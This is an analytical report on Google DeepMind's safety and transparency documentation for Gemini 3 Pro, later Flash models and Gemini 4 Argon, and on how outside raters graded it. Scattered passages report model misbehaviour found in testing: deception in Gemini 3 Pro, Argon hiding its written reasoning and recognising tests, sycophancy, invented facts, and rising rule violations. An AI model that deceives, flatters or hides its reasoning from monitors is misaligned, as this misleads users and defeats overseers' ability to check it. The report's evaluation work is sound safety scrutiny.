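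**Disclosure.** The framework does not commit Google DeepMind to publishing a report on any model. Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. It "may also consider" telling other organisations. Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL, so these provisions would not have required its report. The GovAI researcher suggests that Google DeepMind follow Anthropic, which has committed to publishing reports on the overall risk from its models and to seeking outside review of those reports under certain conditions.

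A new section on internal governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and says Google has assigned responsibility for them. The GovAI researcher points out that it doesn't identify who makes which decisions or who can block a release. Readers of the Gemini 3 Pro report couldn't tell either.

### Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash

Google also used its alert thresholds to justify relying on older results. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card describes a "safety buffer", meaning that if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google can assume that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the threshold in every domain except cybersecurity, so the buffer could cover its successors in the other domains. There was no buffer left in cybersecurity, which explains why Google DeepMind ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

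The logic is sound if Google DeepMind tests often enough and models don't improve faster than it expects. It says it tests "at a fixed cadence", but doesn't give the interval in the card. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out about five months after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

By then, the claim that little had changed was hard to reconcile with Google's own benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) calls Gemini 3.1 Pro the most generally capable model at the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did score higher on some reasoning tests. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) shows the newer model well ahead on several practical tasks.

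| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSWE (long software engineering tasks) | 12% | 37% | 49% |

Google DeepMind nonetheless says that Gemini 3.6 Flash has no "material increases in performance" in the framework's domains, one of which is machine learning research. A model that scores 50% higher on a machine learning benchmark has improved materially in the ordinary sense. Google DeepMind may mean that the model was still far from replacing a research team. That is plausible, but how far it was needs to be tested, and the card reports no new test in that domain.

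Google did run a full assessment on the next model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the results mostly support its earlier verdicts. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model stayed below the alert threshold for both ML R&D CCLs and reached no CCL or TCL. Since it is generally stronger than the two models before it, they probably hadn't reached any CCL or TCL either.

The CBRN result is more concerning, because Gemini 3.7 Flash met the alert threshold and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not. Some expert testers obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. Google DeepMind placed the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. Gemini 3.6 Flash had come out only weeks earlier, with a card that cited results from February. Either the ability appeared very quickly, or Gemini 3.6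 Flash was already close to the threshold. Changes to the tests could also explain part of the difference.

The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash also shows why the GovAI researcher wants a clearer line between significant and severe harm. Google DeepMind ruled out that the model had reached the CBRN TCL, which concerns significant harm, but found that it had met the warning level for severe harm. Both findings can be true because the two levels measure different things, but readers can't work out how the levels relate.

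### When the buffer no longer applies

Gemini 3.8 Flash followed about three weeks later and was, by Android Authority's count, Google's third Flash release in six weeks. At that pace, Google could hardly repeat every human study and expert exercise for each model.

But Gemini 3.7 Flash had met the alert thresholds for CBRN and cybersecurity, so the buffer could not cover its successor in either. Google DeepMind ran extra tests on Gemini 3.5 and 3.6 Flash because the cyber buffer was missing. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card mentions no extra tests for cyber or CBRN. Google DeepMind says only that its "assessments have shown" no material increase in the relevant abilities, without describing those assessments. The conclusion is more believable because the models were released only three weeks apart, though the new model may have been in development for longer than that.

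Google also released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version specialised in finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, and limited it to vetted users in its Fairwind Program. In April 2025, Bankston worried that Google might not publish separate results for versions tuned for cybersecurity. The main Gemini 3.8 Flash card gives no separate results for Flash Cyber.

Another problem with inherited results is that they concern what a model can do, while an update can also change how it behaves. On Google DeepMind's automated tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of rule violations in several languages was 5.4 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, even though the company found no material change in dangerous capability. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also had no safety report of its own, and CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that the security company SplxAI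 found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse.

Google DeepMind reruns its content tests for each Flash model, which is how readers know about the 5.4-point rise. It doesn't publish repeat tests for deception. None of the six cards in the first table, from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, mentions the deceptive tendency that external testers found in Gemini 3 Pro.

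### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Google first gave access only to trusted cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Kovacs (2026) says in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that these defenders have access without the usual guardrails.

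The cover of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives only the month, October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, so the report probably appeared with that post, 13 days after the model's announcement. That doesn't make it late under the parliamentarians' letter, which counts a model as deployed once the public can use it. Version 3.1 of the framework also lets Google skip the full capability assessment for a small, private deployment if its internal reviewers judge the remaining risk acceptable.

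Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. The only government body it had named for Gemini 3 Pro was UK AISI.

The Argon report is almost nine times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's, partly because Google had worse news to explain. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google DeepMind says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three levels: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. "Approaching" is an odd word, since a model that meets an alert threshold is already approaching a CCL, and Gemini 3 Pro had already met the one for cybersecurity. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind used the label "cannot rule out being at the CCL" for a doubtful case. Mowshowitz takes the passage to mean that Argon may have crossed the thresholds.

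If a model may have reached a CCL, its safeguards become the main reason to think it is safe to release, so Google DeepMind spends about eight pages on whether the safeguards cover the right requests and how well they withstand jailbreaks. It had published no such tests for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Argon report's clearest improvement is its coverage of automated AI research. It spends about five pages on the degree of automation inside Google, while the Gemini 3 Pro report had no evidence of how the company's own researchers worked with AI. Google DeepMind finds no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, but says that AI is taking over some parts of the work while people remain involved. This evidence is much closer to what the acceleration CCL describes than a benchmark score is.

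According to Mowshowitz's review, the Gemini 3 Pro report showed that the model's written reasoning was nearly always readable, but not whether the model could hide its reasoning when it had a motive to. He reports that Argon often can, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. He also found that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, but the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

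Mowshowitz welcomed the longer report, but when it gave scores, he often had "no way to tell what they meant". He also accused Google of switching its comparison model between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always came out ahead. He found this clearest on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The report still gives little space to outside testing, with roughly a page each for CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation.

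## How did outside observers rate the documents' depth and openness?

Outside observers gave Google credit for testing a wide range of risks but criticised it for publishing too little evidence for readers to check the results. Mowshowitz found the FSF report "highly frustrating to read", although he saw no severe-risk problem in the model. In an index published in July 2026, a panel of experts gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanford's transparency index came out in December 2025, after Gemini 3 Pro launched, but it scores Gemini 2.5 and so doesn't assess the newer documents.

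### Mowshowitz's review

Mowshowitz doesn't call the release a mistake, and he accepts Google's conclusion on automated AI research. He disagrees on cybersecurity, because he believes the model probably gives attackers substantial help and that Google is playing this down. He also complains more broadly that readers have to take too much on trust. He accuses Google of repeatedly "hiding the football", meaning that it withholds the most important information or makes it hard to understand.

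He objects most to the missing numbers. Google often describes a result or compares two models without giving the figures. In the manipulation study, it published odds ratios without the underlying rates, although the earlier paper it drew on had included such rates. Google therefore can't easily argue that these figures are unsuitable for publication.

Mowshowitz also objects to the hedged language, which he calls "defensive corporate speak". Google says its protections "may" include some safeguards and introduces others with "such as", so readers can't tell which ones Gemini 3 Pro had, and developers and regulators can't assess them.

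Google's use of outside testers puzzled him too. On manipulation, the testers measured how often the model gave harmful replies but not how well it persuaded people, although Google considers persuasiveness more important. He would have expected Google to test everything itself and then bring in outsiders for the areas that matter most.

He thinks Google handles ordinary content safety "importantly worse" than Anthropic or OpenAI, both in the information it gathers and in how it presents it. But he praises Google for treating manipulation as a severe risk at all, and says the other major developers are wrong not to.

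Most of these criticisms are sound, because any reader can confirm that the figures are missing. Mowshowitz's inference that a withheld figure must be bad is weaker. His suspicion is reasonable, since a company has a motive to publish a reassuring result, but companies also withhold information out of habit or legal caution. The figures on AI research and manipulation that Google published in 2026 gave his suspicion little support.

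One commenter on the review was more positive about the timing, crediting Google with publishing its safety results at release. But the commenter was disappointed by how little Google said about external testing and didn't understand why it hadn't named the testers. Google had named four in its launch announcement, but the commenter evidently missed them. A second commenter had also hoped for more detail in many of the places Mowshowitz identified.

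### Ratings of the model's behaviour

Mowshowitz was harsher about the model's everyday behaviour, calling it "seriously misaligned in many ways" because it invents facts, flatters users and tailors its answers to their approval. He thought Google had optimised it too hard for its training objectives. He still considered it an excellent model and was considering making it his main one.

He also quotes Dan Hendrycks, co-author of a benchmark dashboard at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks reported that Gemini did worse than the GPT, Claude and Grok models on jailbreaks, help with bioweapons, overconfidence, deception and harm by agents. Google DeepMind, by contrast, called Gemini 3 Pro its "most secure model yet".

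These judgements are about the model and don't show how well Google documented it, since a developer can describe even a badly behaved model fully and frankly. The model's behaviour is relevant to the documents when they leave out a problem that users are likely to meet. Deception is one example, since it is on Hendrycks's list but isn't one of the two main risks named in the model card.

### The AI Safety Index

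The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to a formal grade for the Gemini 3 Pro report. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey. Google DeepMind was one of the five that answered the survey.

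Seven experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, which covered 37 indicators in total. Each expert graded only some of the domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

Google DeepMind came third of nine with 2.01 points, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic had 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28.

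| Domain | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | C | B- | C+ |
| Information sharing | B- | B+ | B- |
| Governance and accountability | C- | B | C |
| Current harms | C | B- | C |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant here. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for eliciting them, trials with human participants, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws.

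The experts were officially grading Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because that model's card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail, the Future of Life Institute added material from the older report to the experts' evidence sheets and said so in a note. Most of the methods on the sheets come from that report, so the C+ is partly a grade for Gemini 3 Pro's documentation.

This arrangement probably helped Google. The sheets list outside testing under Gemini 3.1 Pro in every severe-risk domain, but that model's card mentions no external testers. An expert relying on the sheets could have credited the newer model with tests that Google had documented only for the older one.

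The sheets also show that Google did well on manipulation, where its entry is the only one of the nine that describes a study with human participants. Anthropic tested its model in simulated influence campaigns, and OpenAI's entry is blank. This supports Mowshowitz's praise of Google for taking the risk seriously, whatever the study's flaws.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Google was slightly behind the other two leaders in the "granularity" of its model cards. The entries on biological and chemical risks show what this means in practice:

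- **OpenAI** gives the size of its tests, including 350 virology questions and 52 laboratory protocols, and compares the model's scores with those of human experts.
- **Anthropic** says that nine biology experts and two chemistry experts took part in its red teaming.
- **Google** names its benchmarks and describes its methods, but the entry has no number of questions or experts and no human score.

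The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all mention tests on versions of the model with fewer refusals or safeguards, but Google's does not. All three leaders still received a C+, so companies with the same grade can differ substantially in what they disclosed.

The experts also noted that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit" of its safety evaluations. The Future of Life Institute adds that outside testing at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI is less independent because the developers pay for it.

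### What the overall grade leaves unclear

Google's overall C is a poor guide to the quality of its reports, because the grade also reflects lawsuits, military work and whistleblower protection. If a better report raised Google's risk assessment grade from C+ to A, that domain would gain about 1.7 points. Because it is one of six domains, the overall score would rise by only about 0.28, from 2.01 to 2.29, which is roughly level with OpenAI's present score.

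The B- for information sharing is even easier to misread, because most of its ten indicators concern matters other than safety reports, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, reports serious incidents or supports regulation. A company also gets credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence.

One of the ten indicators concerns the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute says it measures whether companies keep their pledges to develop safety frameworks. Google could score well on it even if it published a model card months late, so the indicator does not settle the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

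In the safety frameworks domain, the experts credited Google for matching its security levels to RAND's scale but criticised the lack of clear decision-making authority. The index recommends that Google appoint an executive risk officer, arrange an independent audit and make its thresholds measurable. These recommendations concern the framework as it stood in mid-2026, but the Gemini 3 Pro documents had the same gaps.

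Google DeepMind also received a C in the Winter 2025 edition. The Summer edition gives the same grade but doesn't identify the model or documents it was based on. The Future of Life Institute has added two indicators and a new panel member since the Winter edition, so the experts may have thought better of Google's reports after Gemini 3 Pro even though the grade didn't change.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

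*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter and more mechanical method. It scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. To get a point, a company has to disclose specific information, and the researchers wrote an example of a sufficient answer for each indicator.

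The average score was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Google scored 6 points lower than in 2024 and was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. It finished above OpenAI and Meta but below IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Anthropic, so it was fifth at best.

Google's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it disclosed less than before. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, explains that the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter. Scores fell for most of the companies rated in both years.

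None of this concerns Gemini 3 Pro. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 as the Google model, and Wan and colleagues had finalised their scores by October 2025, the month before Gemini 3 Pro's release. Klyman, one of the researchers, started a job at Google that October. The researchers say he took no further part in the project and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

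### Would the Gemini 3 Pro documents have scored higher?

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google's answers on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the scorers' reasons. Google earned 8 of the 34 points for the resources behind the model, such as data and computing power. It earned 3 points on the ten indicators for risks and safeguards.

The table applies some of the same criteria to what Google published about Gemini 3 Pro. The last column is an estimate, not a Stanford score.

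| Indicator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scorers' reason | Likely score for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of acquiring data | 0 | Google gave examples, so the list might be incomplete | 1, because the card lists six types of source |
| Basic model properties | 0 | No model size | 0, because the size is still missing |
| Risks considered | 1 | Google listed them | 1 |
| Results of risk tests | 0 | No precise figures for most of the listed risks | 0, because the card still combines many types of harmful content |
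| Outside testers before release | 0 | No names | 0, because Google named four but left out their terms |
| Number of contracted testers | 0 | No statistics | 0 |
| Effect of safeguards | 0 | No results with and without them | 0 |
| Risk thresholds | 1 | Google explained its CCLs | 1 |

Google would probably score higher on training data. The index covers whether a developer uses public datasets, web crawling, data from its own products, licensed data, human-created data, or model-generated data. The six sources in the Gemini 3 Pro card closely match these categories. Google may have changed its description with the index in mind, but the EU's training data form uses similar categories, so the match doesn't show why Google made the change.

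A one-point gain on these eight indicators would be small given how much else had changed. Google published its severe-risk results on launch day, explained how it reached each verdict and named some of its testers. The index gives little credit for such improvements unless they meet the full requirement. To get credit for outside testing before release, a company normally has to name the testers, explain the terms (including who controls publication) and disclose any payments. A company that names four organisations but not their terms scores zero.

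The scores are also a poor measure of promptness. In an article about the index, Stanford University (2025) criticised Google's "significantly delayed" model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. To earn the point for one indicator, a developer must test a model's capabilities before release and publish the results when it releases the model. Stanford CRFM gave Google that point, although the first card appeared 22 days after the public could use the model.

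The scorers may have counted from general availability in June, which would have meant accepting the distinction between an experimental release and a full one that the British parliamentarians rejected. Or they may have checked only whether the results existed. Either way, a company can earn this point while leaving the public without a safety document for weeks.

### Why the ratings differ

| Assessment | Google model | Evidence considered | Result | What it mainly judges |
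|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Gemini 3 Pro | Model card and FSF report | Critical, with no score | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with added material from the Gemini 3 Pro report | Up to 3 June 2026 | C+ for risk assessment; C overall, third of nine | How broadly and carefully companies test |
| Wan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scores final by October 2025 | Middle group, down 6 points | Whether specific facts are public |

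The commenter who welcomed the launch-day publication was judging a fourth quality, promptness, and Gemini 3 Pro's documents do well on it. A reader can agree with both the commenter and Mowshowitz, because a report can be published on time and still omit the figures needed to check it.

A more complete document also doesn't necessarily provide better evidence. Suppose Company A publishes exact scores on ten easy tests that bear little relation to real attacks, while Company B describes a demanding test in detail but omits some of the scores. Company A would do better on a checklist of disclosures, but readers might have more reason to believe Company B's conclusion.

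Outside observers rated Google better for publishing its risk thresholds than for making them usable. Stanford CRFM, which scored whether the thresholds were public, gave Google the point because it had defined the capabilities that would trigger action. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Google make the thresholds measurable, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed one defined in words.

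All of these assessments are limited because they depend largely on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that merely describes its practices poorly. Google could therefore earn a good grade by reporting good practices that no one has confirmed.

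Two other trackers that examined developers' safety claims in detail, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, stopped too early to cover Gemini 3 Pro. The Future of Life Institute gives September 2025 as the latest update of both. The research organisation SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but it rates companies' safety frameworks, so its scores don't measure how well Google documented a particular model.

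### Google's reasons for withholding details

In its answers for the Stanford index, Google defended many of its omissions. The answers concern Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they show how the company justifies keeping information private.

Google told Stanford CRFM that a detailed account of its training data could help attackers "poison" the data by planting material where a future model will learn from it. Google withheld the amount of computing power because competitors could combine that figure with other technical details to work out its methods. It also declined to publish what outsiders would need to repeat its tests of safeguards, citing safety and security. Instead, it pointed to ShieldGemma, a set of open models that developers can use to check content for harm.

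The argument about safeguards is persuasive. A list of prompts that get past a model's defences would help anyone who wanted to misuse it, and Google could not fix every weakness before others tried the prompts. The same applies to the details of weapons tests. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk, so a fair rating shouldn't penalise Google for leaving out such details.

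Google has a weaker case for withholding facts that reveal nothing about how to cause harm. For several Stanford indicators, including training data size and training duration, it wrote only that it does not disclose the information. When the researchers asked which outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before deployment, Google described its testing programme at length but did not name the organisations or explain why it left them out.

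That description does include details that are missing from the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google told Stanford CRFM that outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- received payment for their time
- could reduce the safety filters or turn them off
- wrote their reports independently of Google DeepMind
- gave Google their raw data as well as their findings
- worked full-time in some groups and part-time in others.

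Google may have used the same terms for Gemini 3 Pro, but readers can't assume so. A similar paragraph in the FSF report would have answered several basic questions about the testers' independence, and it's hard to see how it could have helped an attacker.

Public ratings can also understate how much a company has shared privately. If Google gave a government the full results of its weapons tests, that government could check the verdict, but the public could not. Google would get little credit for this in either index. But private disclosure doesn't help businesses deciding whether to use a model, or researchers looking for mistakes in Google's reasoning.

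Some of the figures critics wanted were evidently safe to publish, since Google released the average score on AI research and some manipulation rates within about four months of the launch.
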